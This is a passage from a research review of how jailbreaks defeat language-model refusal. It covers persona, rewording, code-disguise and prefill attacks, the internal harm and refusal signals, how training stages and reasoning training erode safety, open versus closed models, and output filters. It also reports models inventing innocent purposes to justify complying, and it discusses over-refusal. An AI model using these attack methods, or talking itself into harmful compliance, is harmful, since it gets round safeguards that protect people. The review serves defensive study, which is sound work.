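| Persona, such as DAN | Present | Suppressed | Return strongly |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Present | Return strongly |
| Disguise as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

With the persona prompt, the request still registered as harmful but the model didn't refuse it, so the result is hard to attribute to gullibility. It is what one would expect if the prompt had evoked a character who doesn't refuse. Rewording looks more like deception, because the request no longer registered as harmful. Requests disguised as code resemble the encoded requests whose success Wei and colleagues attributed to gaps in safety training.

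The rewording result also fits poorly with Chua and colleagues' conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Either the refusal signal needs the harm signal to take effect, or it measures something slightly different from the decision to refuse.

Training Llama further so that the two signals rose together gave some support to the overall picture. It cut the success rate of the rewording attack from 47.0% to 6.0%, but that of the coding disguise only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The researchers' explanation is that training can strengthen a signal only where some of it already exists.

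A missing harm signal may still be a measurement error. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a harm detector on the activations of a small Qwen model. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful prompts worded like its training examples, but only 0.49 for unsafe prompts from another collection. A request disguised as code is even further from ordinary wording, so a low score could mean that the model did not represent the harm or that the detector failed to pick it up. Chua and colleagues suggest including such disguised requests among the examples used to find the directions.

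### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

If attacks suppress different signals, a detector trained to spot some attacks may miss others. Kirch, Field and Casper, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on Gemma-7B-IT with 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 methods. The methods' median success rate was 4%, and only nine exceeded 10%.

The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, was right 93% of the time. A small neural network, which can also pick up combinations of activations, was right 87% of the time. When the researchers left one attack method out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the network, where guessing would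 give 50%, so what predicts success for one method evidently predicts it poorly for another.

Kirch and colleagues also argue that the features behind jailbreaks are partly nonlinear, meaning that no single direction captures them. They support this by using the probes to alter the model's activations. Changes guided by the neural network probe could raise attack success from 17% to 74% or lower it to 6%, while changes guided by the linear probe could raise it only to 26% or lower it only to 12%. The probes' accuracy doesn't support the claim, since the linear probe did better on both tests. The evidence is also limited to one model and to probes that read a single layer.

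In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and measured how adding each effective one to a harmful request shifted the model's activations. In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Subtracting the shift of one type often stopped jailbreaks of another type from working, even when one of the two was a nonsense string. A random change of the same size did much less. Subtraction also worked across types in three Llama models with stronger alignment, though on fewer attacks.

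A weaker internal signal that the request is harmful seems to be one thing these jailbreaks have in common. Effective jailbreaks reduced this signal in most of the models, but larger reductions didn't clearly make them more effective. When Ball and colleagues removed the harm direction from the activation shifts the jailbreaks cause, the shifts remained nearly as similar to one another, so they must have something else in common too.

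The two findings are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Ball and colleagues asked what changes when a jailbreak is added to a request, while Kirch and colleagues asked what separates successful attempts from failed ones. Attacks may share a component that can be targeted to block them, even though their success also depends on details that differ between methods. The samples also differ, since Ball and colleagues left out two kinds of encoded request, which are among the most likely to work differently from other attacks.

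In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested seven attack strategies on five models to find which parts of a model produce such shifts. Jailbreaks strengthened components that favour agreeing, weakened those that favour refusing, and moved the model's representation of the harmful request towards its representations of safe requests.

### Continuing the text or refusing

Two studies from 2026 look inside the model for the conflict between continuing text and refusing that Wei and colleagues had inferred from behaviour.

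Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The attack they used places text just outside the user's message to prompt the model to continue the text instead of replying. They ran Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without the attack, copied the activity of one head at a time from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Only a few of the model's hundreds of heads made much difference.

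They then switched these heads off. Without some of them the attack succeeded more often, so the researchers called those safety heads. Without others it succeeded less often, and they called those continuation heads. Turning heads up had the opposite effects. On one set of harmful requests the attack normally worked 16.0% of the time. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. (The replies were only 32 tokens long, so the figures show whether the model began to comply, not how much help it would have given.)

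Safety heads did different jobs in different models. To separate recognizing harm from refusing, Deng and colleagues used a task in which the model had to accept harmful instructions and refuse harmless ones. Switching off Llama's safety heads reduced the share of harmful instructions it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so those heads mainly helped it recognize harm. Qwen2.5-7B still identified 97.1% with its safety heads off. Turning them up reduced its score to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused when the task required it to accept. Training that produces similar behaviour in two models can therefore leave them with different internal mechanisms, and a repair designed for one may not work for the other.

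Kwon studied prefills, which isolate the conflict well because they come after the prompt and can't alter what the model has already computed about the request. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harm signal remained strong for the requests that the model now answered, with an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left them at 1%. This result alone could mean that the prefill had been suppressing a safety mechanism, which then recovered. To check, Kwon repeated the test on the base version of the model. Harmful content fell from 64% of replies to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the comparison test.

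The base model has no safety mechanism to suppress, so the prefill must work largely through the ordinary tendency to continue a text. Safety training mainly affects what happens when that tendency weakens. The chat model then shifts about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model does. A 7-billion-parameter base model depended on the prefill in the same way, but refusals did not clearly return in the chat model of that size.

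Kwon found that switching off any single attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B made no difference to its refusals, which seems to conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues. But Kwon used plain harmful requests, which the model always refused, whereas Deng and colleagues tested their model under attack. A single head may be enough to change the outcome when the model is close to both refusing and complying, but too weak to do so when it is strongly inclined to refuse.

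A similar difference may explain why Kwon found no single direction for the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Kwon compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. That is a much finer distinction, and Kwon's comparison used only 70 cases.

### Why the refusal signal can come too late

Chua and colleagues found that both signals returned within the first 32 tokens of most jailbroken replies. In those replies, the model kept writing even though it was registering its own output as harmful.

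Kwon's experiments show that the harm signal has to arrive early in the reply to restore many refusals. Kwon used a prefill on Qwen2.5-1.5B and then added the signal to the model. Adding it over the first half of the reply, which consisted of the prefill and about seven further tokens, brought refusals back to 42%. Adding it throughout the reply gave a similar 41%. Adding it only in the second half restored just 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the first token restored 9%. The outcome is therefore settled over a short run of early tokens, not at the first token alone. Part of the effect comes from disruption, because a random signal of the same strength restored 14% in a similar test.

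The invented example helps explain the delay. Recognizing harm at token 50 helps only if it also makes the model more likely to refuse at that point, and ordinary training gives the model almost no practice at refusing partway through a response. Meanwhile, each harmful sentence already written makes another one more likely.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the harm signal may be strong somewhere other than the reply itself. The signal became clearer as a harmful reply grew longer, but mainly when the researchers inserted the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and measured the model's activity at those tokens. It was much weaker at the last token of the reply. The paper's abstract attributes this to training, in which models repeatedly learned to refuse at those opening tokens. Chua and colleagues did find a strong signal in the reply itself, but they averaged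 over 32 tokens, which can reveal a pattern too faint to see in one.

### How far the findings carry

To read or change a model's activations, researchers need its weights, so they have studied open models, and mostly small ones.

| Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, Gemma | 7 billion |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 open chat models | 1.8 to 72 billion |
| Kirch and colleagues | Gemma | 7 billion |
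| Ball and colleagues | Seven open chat models | 3 to 14 billion |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 2, Qwen2.5 | 7 billion |
| Kwon | Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Phi-3 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion, with some checks at 7 and 14 billion |
| Chua and colleagues | Five families | 7 to 14 billion, with two models at 70 and 72 billion |

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applies the refusal direction to two models with 8 billion parameters.

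These findings may extend to the largest closed models, because shallow alignment comes from what the usual training rewards, and a larger model would get the same rewards. In the 2024 version of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues say they chose Llama 2 and Gemma because those models' safety training was closest to that of leading closed models. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was also sensitive to how its reply began. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in every model they tried, up to 72 billion parameters.

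But developers of closed models may since have trained them to recover partway through a harmful reply, and outsiders can't check. The models that Qi, Deng and Kwon studied also reply directly, while many current models reason at length first, which gives them more opportunity to reconsider. The importance of the first few visible words is therefore the finding least certain to apply to current models.

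Size alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. The coding disguise worked on 35.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 68.8% of requests to the 70-billion-parameter version. Chua and colleagues attribute the higher compliance of larger models partly to a better understanding of adversarial prompts, and Wei and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument about encoded requests. Timm and colleagues found resistance in two closed models, but they tested whole services, so their results don't show that refusal is any deeper inside those models.

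## Does more alignment training make a model harder to jailbreak?

Some alignment training makes a model much harder to jailbreak than none, but adding more does not always help. The clearest evidence comes from attacking the same model after each stage of its training, since its size and design stay the same. Comparisons between different developers' models are more common but harder to interpret, because the models differ in many ways at once.

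### One model at four stages

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published a copy of the model from each stage of training, starting with the base model. The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which included some safety examples. Preference training then shifted the model towards the better answer in each of many pairs. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

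The simplest of the three attacks puts each harmful request into a disguise picked at random from eight taken from Wei and colleagues. The attacker had up to ten tries at each of 200 requests, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

| Copy of Tülu 3 | Requests that succeeded within ten tries | Computation needed to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 9.2 TFLOPs |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 52.4 TFLOPs |
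| After preference training | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 25.7 TFLOPs |

(A TFLOP here is a trillion arithmetic operations. A modern graphics card gets through any of these amounts in about a second, so the figures are useful for comparing the copies but say little about what an attack would cost.)

Supervised fine-tuning halved the success rate and made the attack take nearly six times as much computation. The two later training stages undid most of that improvement. The finished model, the version most people would download, still took almost three times as much computation to attack as the base model, but the attack succeeded within ten tries on nine in ten requests.

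The decline looks steeper per try. If tries were independent and all requests equally hard, success rates of 50%, 67% and 90% over ten tries would correspond to about 7%, 10% and 21% per try. Requests differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the last two stages may have tripled the chance of success per try.

The other two attacks also succeeded least often after supervised fine-tuning and most often after reinforcement learning. When a second model rewrote a request each time it was refused, the success rate was 42% after supervised fine-tuning, 75% after preference training and 79% after reinforcement learning. An automated search for nonsense strings succeeded 31%, 52% and 54% of the time at the same three stages. Results were similar on a second benchmark of 100 requests, although it shares some requests with the first.

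A small automated judge, Llama-3.1-8B, scored all the answers, but it was given the attacker's latest prompt instead of the original request. This matters most for the rewriting attack, because rewriting can gradually make a request harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the final prompt asked how to share open-source software, and the judge still counted the answer as a successful attack. The disguises keep the original request in the prompt, so their figures are more trustworthy. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models lose as much resistance in the later stages.

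A second model family shows a milder version of the pattern. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) put plain harmful requests to versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same institute. On one set of requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The ordinary chat version did so 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of training. On another set, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end of training. Preference training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning then partly reversed the increase on the first set.

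The version of OLMo 3 trained to reason at length followed this pattern less closely. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, its unsafe rate fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on the first set but rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on the second. A model is therefore not always safest right after supervised fine-tuning, but in both families the first stage of alignment training produced the largest gain in safety.

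### What the later stages teach

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 lost resistance to jailbreaks because of what the later training stages rewarded. The preference data was a fixed collection with few hostile prompts, which a model can overfit. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers but not well-judged refusals. They did not test this explanation by changing the data.

The last stages of a model's training may teach it only to be useful. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) reused Tülu 3's recipe on smaller models and report that the safety examples enter during supervised fine-tuning. They also note that the reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2, which has a closely related recipe, add no safety data.

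If that is the reason, the same methods should improve safety when the training data is about safety, and they do. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared several methods using matched safety data and found that preference training gave the strongest resistance to jailbreaks, though further training on harmless material could later weaken it. In *SAVeR²* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded safe behaviour raised the share of jailbreak prompts in one collection that Qwen3-4B-Thinking resisted from 84% to 100%. Other kinds of attack might still succeed, but the result shows that reinforcement learning need not weaken refusal.

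Results from Latif and colleagues also suggest that the choice of reward affects how often a model gives unsafe answers. They tested several copies of OLMo 3 that had gone straight from base training to reinforcement learning. The copy rewarded for general chat gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The copy rewarded for following instructions precisely gave unsafe answers to only 10.3%. The training data also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

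Safety training can fail to make a model harder to jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety.

| Attack, with up to ten tries | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 98% | 75% |
| Disguises | 86% | 83% |
| Search for nonsense strings | 36% | 67% |

The extra training clearly helped against rewriting and barely helped against disguises, but it made the model much more vulnerable to nonsense strings. The researchers point out that SafeRL was trained on hostile prompts in ordinary language, while the search finds strings that look nothing like them. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why the attack's success rate nearly doubled. The result would fit Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that alignment makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though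 this experiment can't confirm it.

SafeRL's protection was also uneven across subjects. Reaching 50% success with the disguises took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, the attack was more efficient against SafeRL than against the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the cause is unbalanced training data, since earlier work found that some kinds of harm get more than three times as many safety examples as others. A developer can therefore add a lot of alignment training and barely improve protection on the most dangerous subjects.

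### How learning to reason can undo refusal

Many developers now train finished chat models further to reason through mathematics or programming problems. The training data contains nothing harmful, yet the models may afterwards answer harmful requests they used to refuse. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 plainly harmful requests. The original chat models had answered fewer than 5% of the requests, but after reasoning training they answered between 60% and 95%.

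Those rates include weak answers, because a reply counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail. The comparison with the original models is still fair, and the change is far too large for the scoring rule to explain.

The researchers named the effect after a pattern in the models' written reasoning, where a model effectively supplied its own jailbreak. It would note that a request was harmful, then suggest an innocent purpose the user had never mentioned, such as research or fiction, and go on to help. This reasoning appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, so it accounts for only part of the problem.

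Forgetting what is harmful doesn't seem to be the cause, because the models were right 95% to 99% of the time when the researchers asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe. The researchers then looked inside one of the models, s1.1-7B, a Qwen chat model that had been given one round of supervised training on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. Before s1.1-7B began to reason, its internal signal for complying was already much stronger than the original Qwen model's.

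To measure the effect of the excuses, Yong and Bach stopped the model after each one, had it write a different sentence in the same place, and measured the signals again. The excuses raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on their scale and lowered the signal for perceived harm by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed each signal by 0.2 or less. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal after an excuse, the model often went back to refusing. This is close to the gullibility explanation of jailbreaks, except that the model is misled by an excuse it wrote itself.

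Reasoning may also weaken safety without any change to the weights. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of four sizes with reasoning mode on and off, and found more unsafe final answers with it on at every size. The increases ranged from 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, and the smallest, in the 8-billion-parameter model, could have been chance.

The way a model learns to reason seems to affect its safety a good deal. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer. Supervised training raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

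They also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, and way r earns a reward with probability g(r). Reinforcement learning that also penalizes moving too far from the starting model ends up with

p_new(r) = p_old(r) × e^(g(r)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of that penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Call the weight e^(g(r)/β) w, and let s be the probability that a way of responding is safe. The average safety of the model then changes by

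Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both terms worked out on the starting model. If safe and unsafe ways of responding earn rewards equally often, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was. If unsafe ones earn more, safety falls. Take a model that refuses a request 90% of the time, and suppose that complying always earns the reward and refusing never does. With β at 0.5, the weight on complying is e², about 7.4, and compliance rises from 10% to about 45%.

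The formula shows how rewarding helpfulness on the wrong prompts could gradually reduce refusals. It is less useful for understanding mathematics training, because it treats every prompt separately. A harmful request has no correct numerical answer, so the reward never applies to it directly. The risk is that habits learned in mathematics training will carry over to other prompts.

The averages also make reinforcement learning look somewhat safer than it is, because several of the models that Cho and colleagues tested refused little to begin with. One answered 62.6% of the largest set of harmful requests before the training. Their 32-billion-parameter chat model is a better test, since it started at 9.9% on that set. Reinforcement learning raised that to 15.7%, while two kinds of supervised reasoning training raised it to 27.5% and 50.3%. On four smaller sets, reinforcement learning made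 little difference. It seems to weaken refusal less than supervised training does, but a model can still become unsafe, as happened to one in Yong and Bach's sample that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

A small amount of safety data repairs much of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on the original 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety. Its scores in mathematics and science did not fall.

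| Harmful answers from s1.1-7B | Without safety examples | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| The same requests with a prefill | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| A large collection of varied jailbreaks | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The retrained model still made excuses in about 37% of the cases where it ended up giving a safe answer, but it had become less inclined to act on them.

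Protection was weaker against real jailbreaks than against plain harmful requests, and more training examples of the same sort would probably not have changed that. The varied jailbreaks succeeded 24.6% of the time against a Llama model trained with 50 of these examples, and 21.4% of the time against a comparable model trained on the full set of 1,000. Another method, which teaches a model to recover from flawed reasoning, lowered the rate to 11.3%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data needs to include adversarial prompts as well as openly harmful ones.

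### Do developers' priorities show in their models?

Many studies compare finished models because those are what users choose between. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a team at Cisco attacked eight open-weight models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker builds up to a harmful request over several messages. On average, single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time and conversations 64.21%.

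| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The Cisco team attributes the pattern to developers' priorities. Meta's documentation puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms. The team found no discussion of safety in Alibaba's or DeepSeek's technical reports. These four companies made the four models that did worst in conversation, while the two that did best came from Google and OpenAI, which had written more about safety.

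The match is striking, but eight models are too few to establish its cause. What a company writes about safety is a poor measure of how much alignment training it did. Gemma 3 is especially hard to compare because Cisco tested its 1-billion-parameter version alongside models many times larger. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or fail to produce anything harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems, and its report recommends such products.

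The differences between single prompts and conversations are more informative. Qwen3-32B resisted single prompts better than Gemma 3 did, but attacks on it succeeded in most conversations. We would expect this if its refusal training had consisted mostly of isolated requests, which would be another case of alignment that covers some kinds of input but not others.

Alignment training can cover some harmful topics better than others, and even plain requests can reveal the gaps. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot benchmark on 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. It used no jailbreaks and tried each prompt once. About a third of the responses would still have given real help to someone planning an attack. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about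 less obvious topics, such as avoiding detection.

The pilot framed requests with the same technical content in different ways. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. Compliance evidently depended heavily on a claim that anyone can make and no model can check. Some people who make it are telling the truth, so refusing them all would also turn away real researchers.

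### Are closed models more heavily aligned?

In the pilot, whether a model was open or closed was not the important difference. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the open MiniMax close behind. However, only four of the 27 models were closed, and two of the open ones were copies from which someone had deliberately removed the refusal training. The pilot therefore shows that an open model can rank near the top, but it provides little evidence about the average closed model.

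Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They found that putting harmful requests into verse raised the success rate on 24 of 25 models. They concluded that closed models had no systematic advantage, and that the developer mattered more than whether the weights were public.

Their own results for individual models don't fully support the first conclusion. The table shows their averages by group for two sets of prompts, one of 20 written by hand and one of 1,200 that a model converted automatically.

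| Group | Handwritten prompts | Converted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 open-weight models | 76% | 54% |
| 13 closed models | 49% | 33% |
| Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic (6) | 18% | 5% |
| Closed models from other developers (7) | 76% | 57% |

Closed models did better on average, by more than 20 percentage points on both sets, but the whole advantage came from two companies. As a group, the closed models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral were about as vulnerable as the open ones. Closing a model evidently doesn't make it resistant, and the second conclusion of Bisconti and colleagues is well supported.

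Comparing models from one company removes some of the other differences. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b complied with 50% of the handwritten prompts and its closed GPT-5 with 10%. On the converted prompts, the rates were much closer, at 8.9% and 6.1%. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max complied with more of the handwritten prompts than its open Qwen3-32B (90% against 70%) but fewer of the converted ones (55% against 69%). The converted prompts deserve more weight, because there were only 20 handwritten prompts and each one shifts the rate by five percentage points.

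These results don't isolate the effect of alignment training, because the researchers tested the closed models through their normal services. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models more thoroughly, placed better filters around them, or both.

### How rankings change with the test

The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open models with ten prompts about antisemitism, weapons and related subjects. Its report, *The Safety Divide*, excludes gpt-oss-20b as an outlier and ranks Phi-4 first and Gemma 3 last. In Cisco's test conversations, Gemma 3 had done much better than Phi-4.

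| Model | Cisco, conversation (lower is safer) | Cisco, single prompt (lower is safer) | ADL guardrail score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 25.86% | 15.33% | 57 |
| Phi-4 | 54.20% | 6.35% | 84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.66% | 6.35% | 99 |

Much of the disagreement disappears in the middle column. The ADL used single prompts, and on single prompts Cisco also found Phi-4 safer than Gemma 3. Phi-4 seems to be good at refusing an isolated request and less good at holding out through a conversation. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model for the job. (The two studies may also have used different sizes of Gemma 3.)

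The scoring method is also a problem. The ADL searched the answers for harmful keywords and for phrases typical of refusal or evasion, then combined the three results. Under this method, gpt-oss-20b scored 99 partly because it refused nearly everything. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75, below the older GPT-4o at 94. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to give partial, high-level answers where an older model would have refused, so its lower score may reflect that change of style, some real harm, or both. A keyword search can't separate the two, because it can't distinguish a warning about a weapon from advice on getting one.

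Even a perfect test would apply only to the particular model tested. Chang, Kuo and colleagues trained 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters, and gave them all the same safety training. They used 25 different collections of pre-training text, with three runs on each that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. The most effective jailbreak was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pre-training run, and in 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text.

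The choice of text mattered more for how often a model gave in than for which prompts it gave in to. It accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in how often they gave in, compared with 32% for the pre-training run and 19% for the order of the later training examples, all with wide margins of error. The models were very small, and the study counted answers that weren't refusals without measuring how useful they were. But if larger models behave similarly, some of the gap between two developers' models is luck, and a jailbreak's failure on one model is weak evidence of how well its developer trained it.

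### The case for light alignment

Developers who do little refusal training are not always being careless. They have several arguments for it, and some are strong.

Meta argues that the people who deploy a model should decide what it refuses. A poison that a children's tutor should never discuss may be a routine topic for a toxicologist or a crime novelist. The developer of an open model can't foresee all these uses, but a deployer knows its users and can add suitable filters. The ADL, a critic of open models, accepts that many uses of them are valuable, such as a bank summarizing regulatory documents or a browser running a private assistant on the user's own device.

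Leaving safety to the deployer works when the deployer is competent. Latif and colleagues argue that nobody can assume users of open models will add guardrails, so they tested their own safety training without any. Many small models run on personal computers, where the deployer and the user are the same person. Making a model too strict is also a less serious mistake than making it too permissive, because a specialist can retrain a strict model to refuse less, while a small firm may not know how to make a permissive one resist attacks, or even notice that it is vulnerable.

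Over-refusal is a more serious objection, because it harms people who have done nothing wrong. A model that refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdoses or a programmer's question about how to kill a process fails legitimate users, who may switch to a model with no safeguards. In the ADL's test, gpt-oss-20b's refusals show how a model can get a near-perfect safety score while being of little use. Earlier work that Latif and colleagues cite found that adding safety examples to Llama models' training data made them refuse too many harmless requests.

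But light alignment is a crude remedy for this, because a model can refuse too much and still be vulnerable. Claude v1.3 refused harmless role-play but could still be jailbroken with encoded requests. Training can address both faults by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Latif and colleagues retrained a small reasoning model, half of their 30 training prompts were harmless, and they rewarded the model for answering those helpfully. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, though they acknowledge that they didn't properly test whether over-refusal rose.

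Researchers in particular need models that don't refuse. The stage-by-stage comparisons of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were possible only because the Allen Institute for AI had published earlier versions of the models, including base models with no refusal training. People who test defences also need models that will write hostile prompts. These are good reasons to publish a clearly labelled base model next to the finished one, as the institute does, but weaker reasons to leave the finished chat model lightly aligned, since researchers would still have the base model. Attackers would have it too, so publishing both protects ordinary users of the chat model much better than it prevents deliberate misuse.

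The remaining argument against more safety training is that it takes expertise and time and can make a model less capable. A small developer may have no specialists in weapons or hacking to write and check training examples, and the work takes time away from making the model competitive. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger alignment made models reason less well.

Cost is a poor excuse for a developer whose model answers plainly harmful requests, though it may excuse a small developer whose model falls to a clever new attack. Yong and Bach taught basic refusal with 50 examples and no measurable loss in reasoning, which any developer who can afford to train a reasoning model can also afford. Resistance to determined attacks is more expensive. Latif and colleagues used only 30 prompts, but the training generated 90,000 answers, which a much larger model had to grade. Even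 50 well-chosen examples left a model open to about one in five of the varied jailbreaks.

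## What does holding the weights add?

Someone who downloads a model gets its refusal training, but not the service its developer runs around it. They can run their private copy without filters, write every word the model reads, try as often as they like unobserved, retrain the model, and keep it permanently. Casper and colleagues point out that these same freedoms make open-weight models useful and their risks hard to manage.

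A middle case arises when a company with enough hardware downloads the weights and sells access to them. Its customers then depend on what the company chooses to filter, log or allow.

| | Developer's own service | Another company hosting the weights | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer sets them | The host sets them, or leaves them out | Only if the user wants them |
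| Text at the start of the reply | Some services accept it, others block it | Depends on the host | The user can always write it |
| Repeated tries | The developer can log them and close the account | The host can do the same | Nobody sees them |
| Changes to the weights | Only through a retraining service, if the developer sells one | Usually only by the host | The user can make any change |
| Withdrawal of a faulty model | The developer can replace it for everyone | One host can drop it while others keep it | Nobody can force it |

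### Running a model without its filters

Attacking the same weights with and without filters is the most direct way to measure what the filters add. Anthropic did this in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective kinds then known and some designed to get past the filters. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the filters on.

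Both figures describe a model with the same training. If Anthropic had published the weights, the 86% figure would have applied to anyone running them at home, while the 4.4% figure applied to customers of the service. The exact gap means little today, because the model dates from 2024, Anthropic ran the test itself, and the prompts were fixed, whereas a person can adapt after a failure. But the gap is so wide that refusal training can't have blocked most of these prompts.

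Filters have since improved and now need less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's newer system, reports that human testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get highly detailed answers to all the test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that the filters add about 1% to the computation. Running costs are therefore no longer a good reason for a host to leave filters out, though it would still have to build or buy them.

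The evidence from an open model is less clear. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, which used a filter, with the official weights run without a filter on Together, a company that hosts open models.

| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service, with filter | Official weights on Together, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4.0% |
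| Attempted persuasion for plainly harmful aims | 0% | 58% |

The difference can't all be attributed to the filter, because the model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together. The refusal figures are also rough, since an appendix to the audit gives different ones without explaining why. The filter's effect on harmless requests is clearer, because most of those "refusals" were empty replies that didn't come from the model. In a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, 93.1% of the questions got an empty reply.

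Such a filter gives honest users a reason to leave once the weights are public. A biologist who gets only blank replies from Moonshot can use the same model at Together, and a host can attract customers by filtering less. A developer that runs the only copy of a model can impose a clumsy filter and improve it later, because users can't get that model elsewhere.

### Writing the start of the reply

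A chat model reads a single stream of text containing the system prompt, the user's message, formatting tokens and its reply so far. On a hosted service, the host's software assembles this stream and the user fills in one part, but someone running the model on a private machine can write all of it, including the start of the model's reply (a prefill).

In symbols, a model given a request x normally draws the first token of its reply from P(y₁ | x). If someone has already written k tokens of the reply, the first token that the model chooses for itself comes from

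P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

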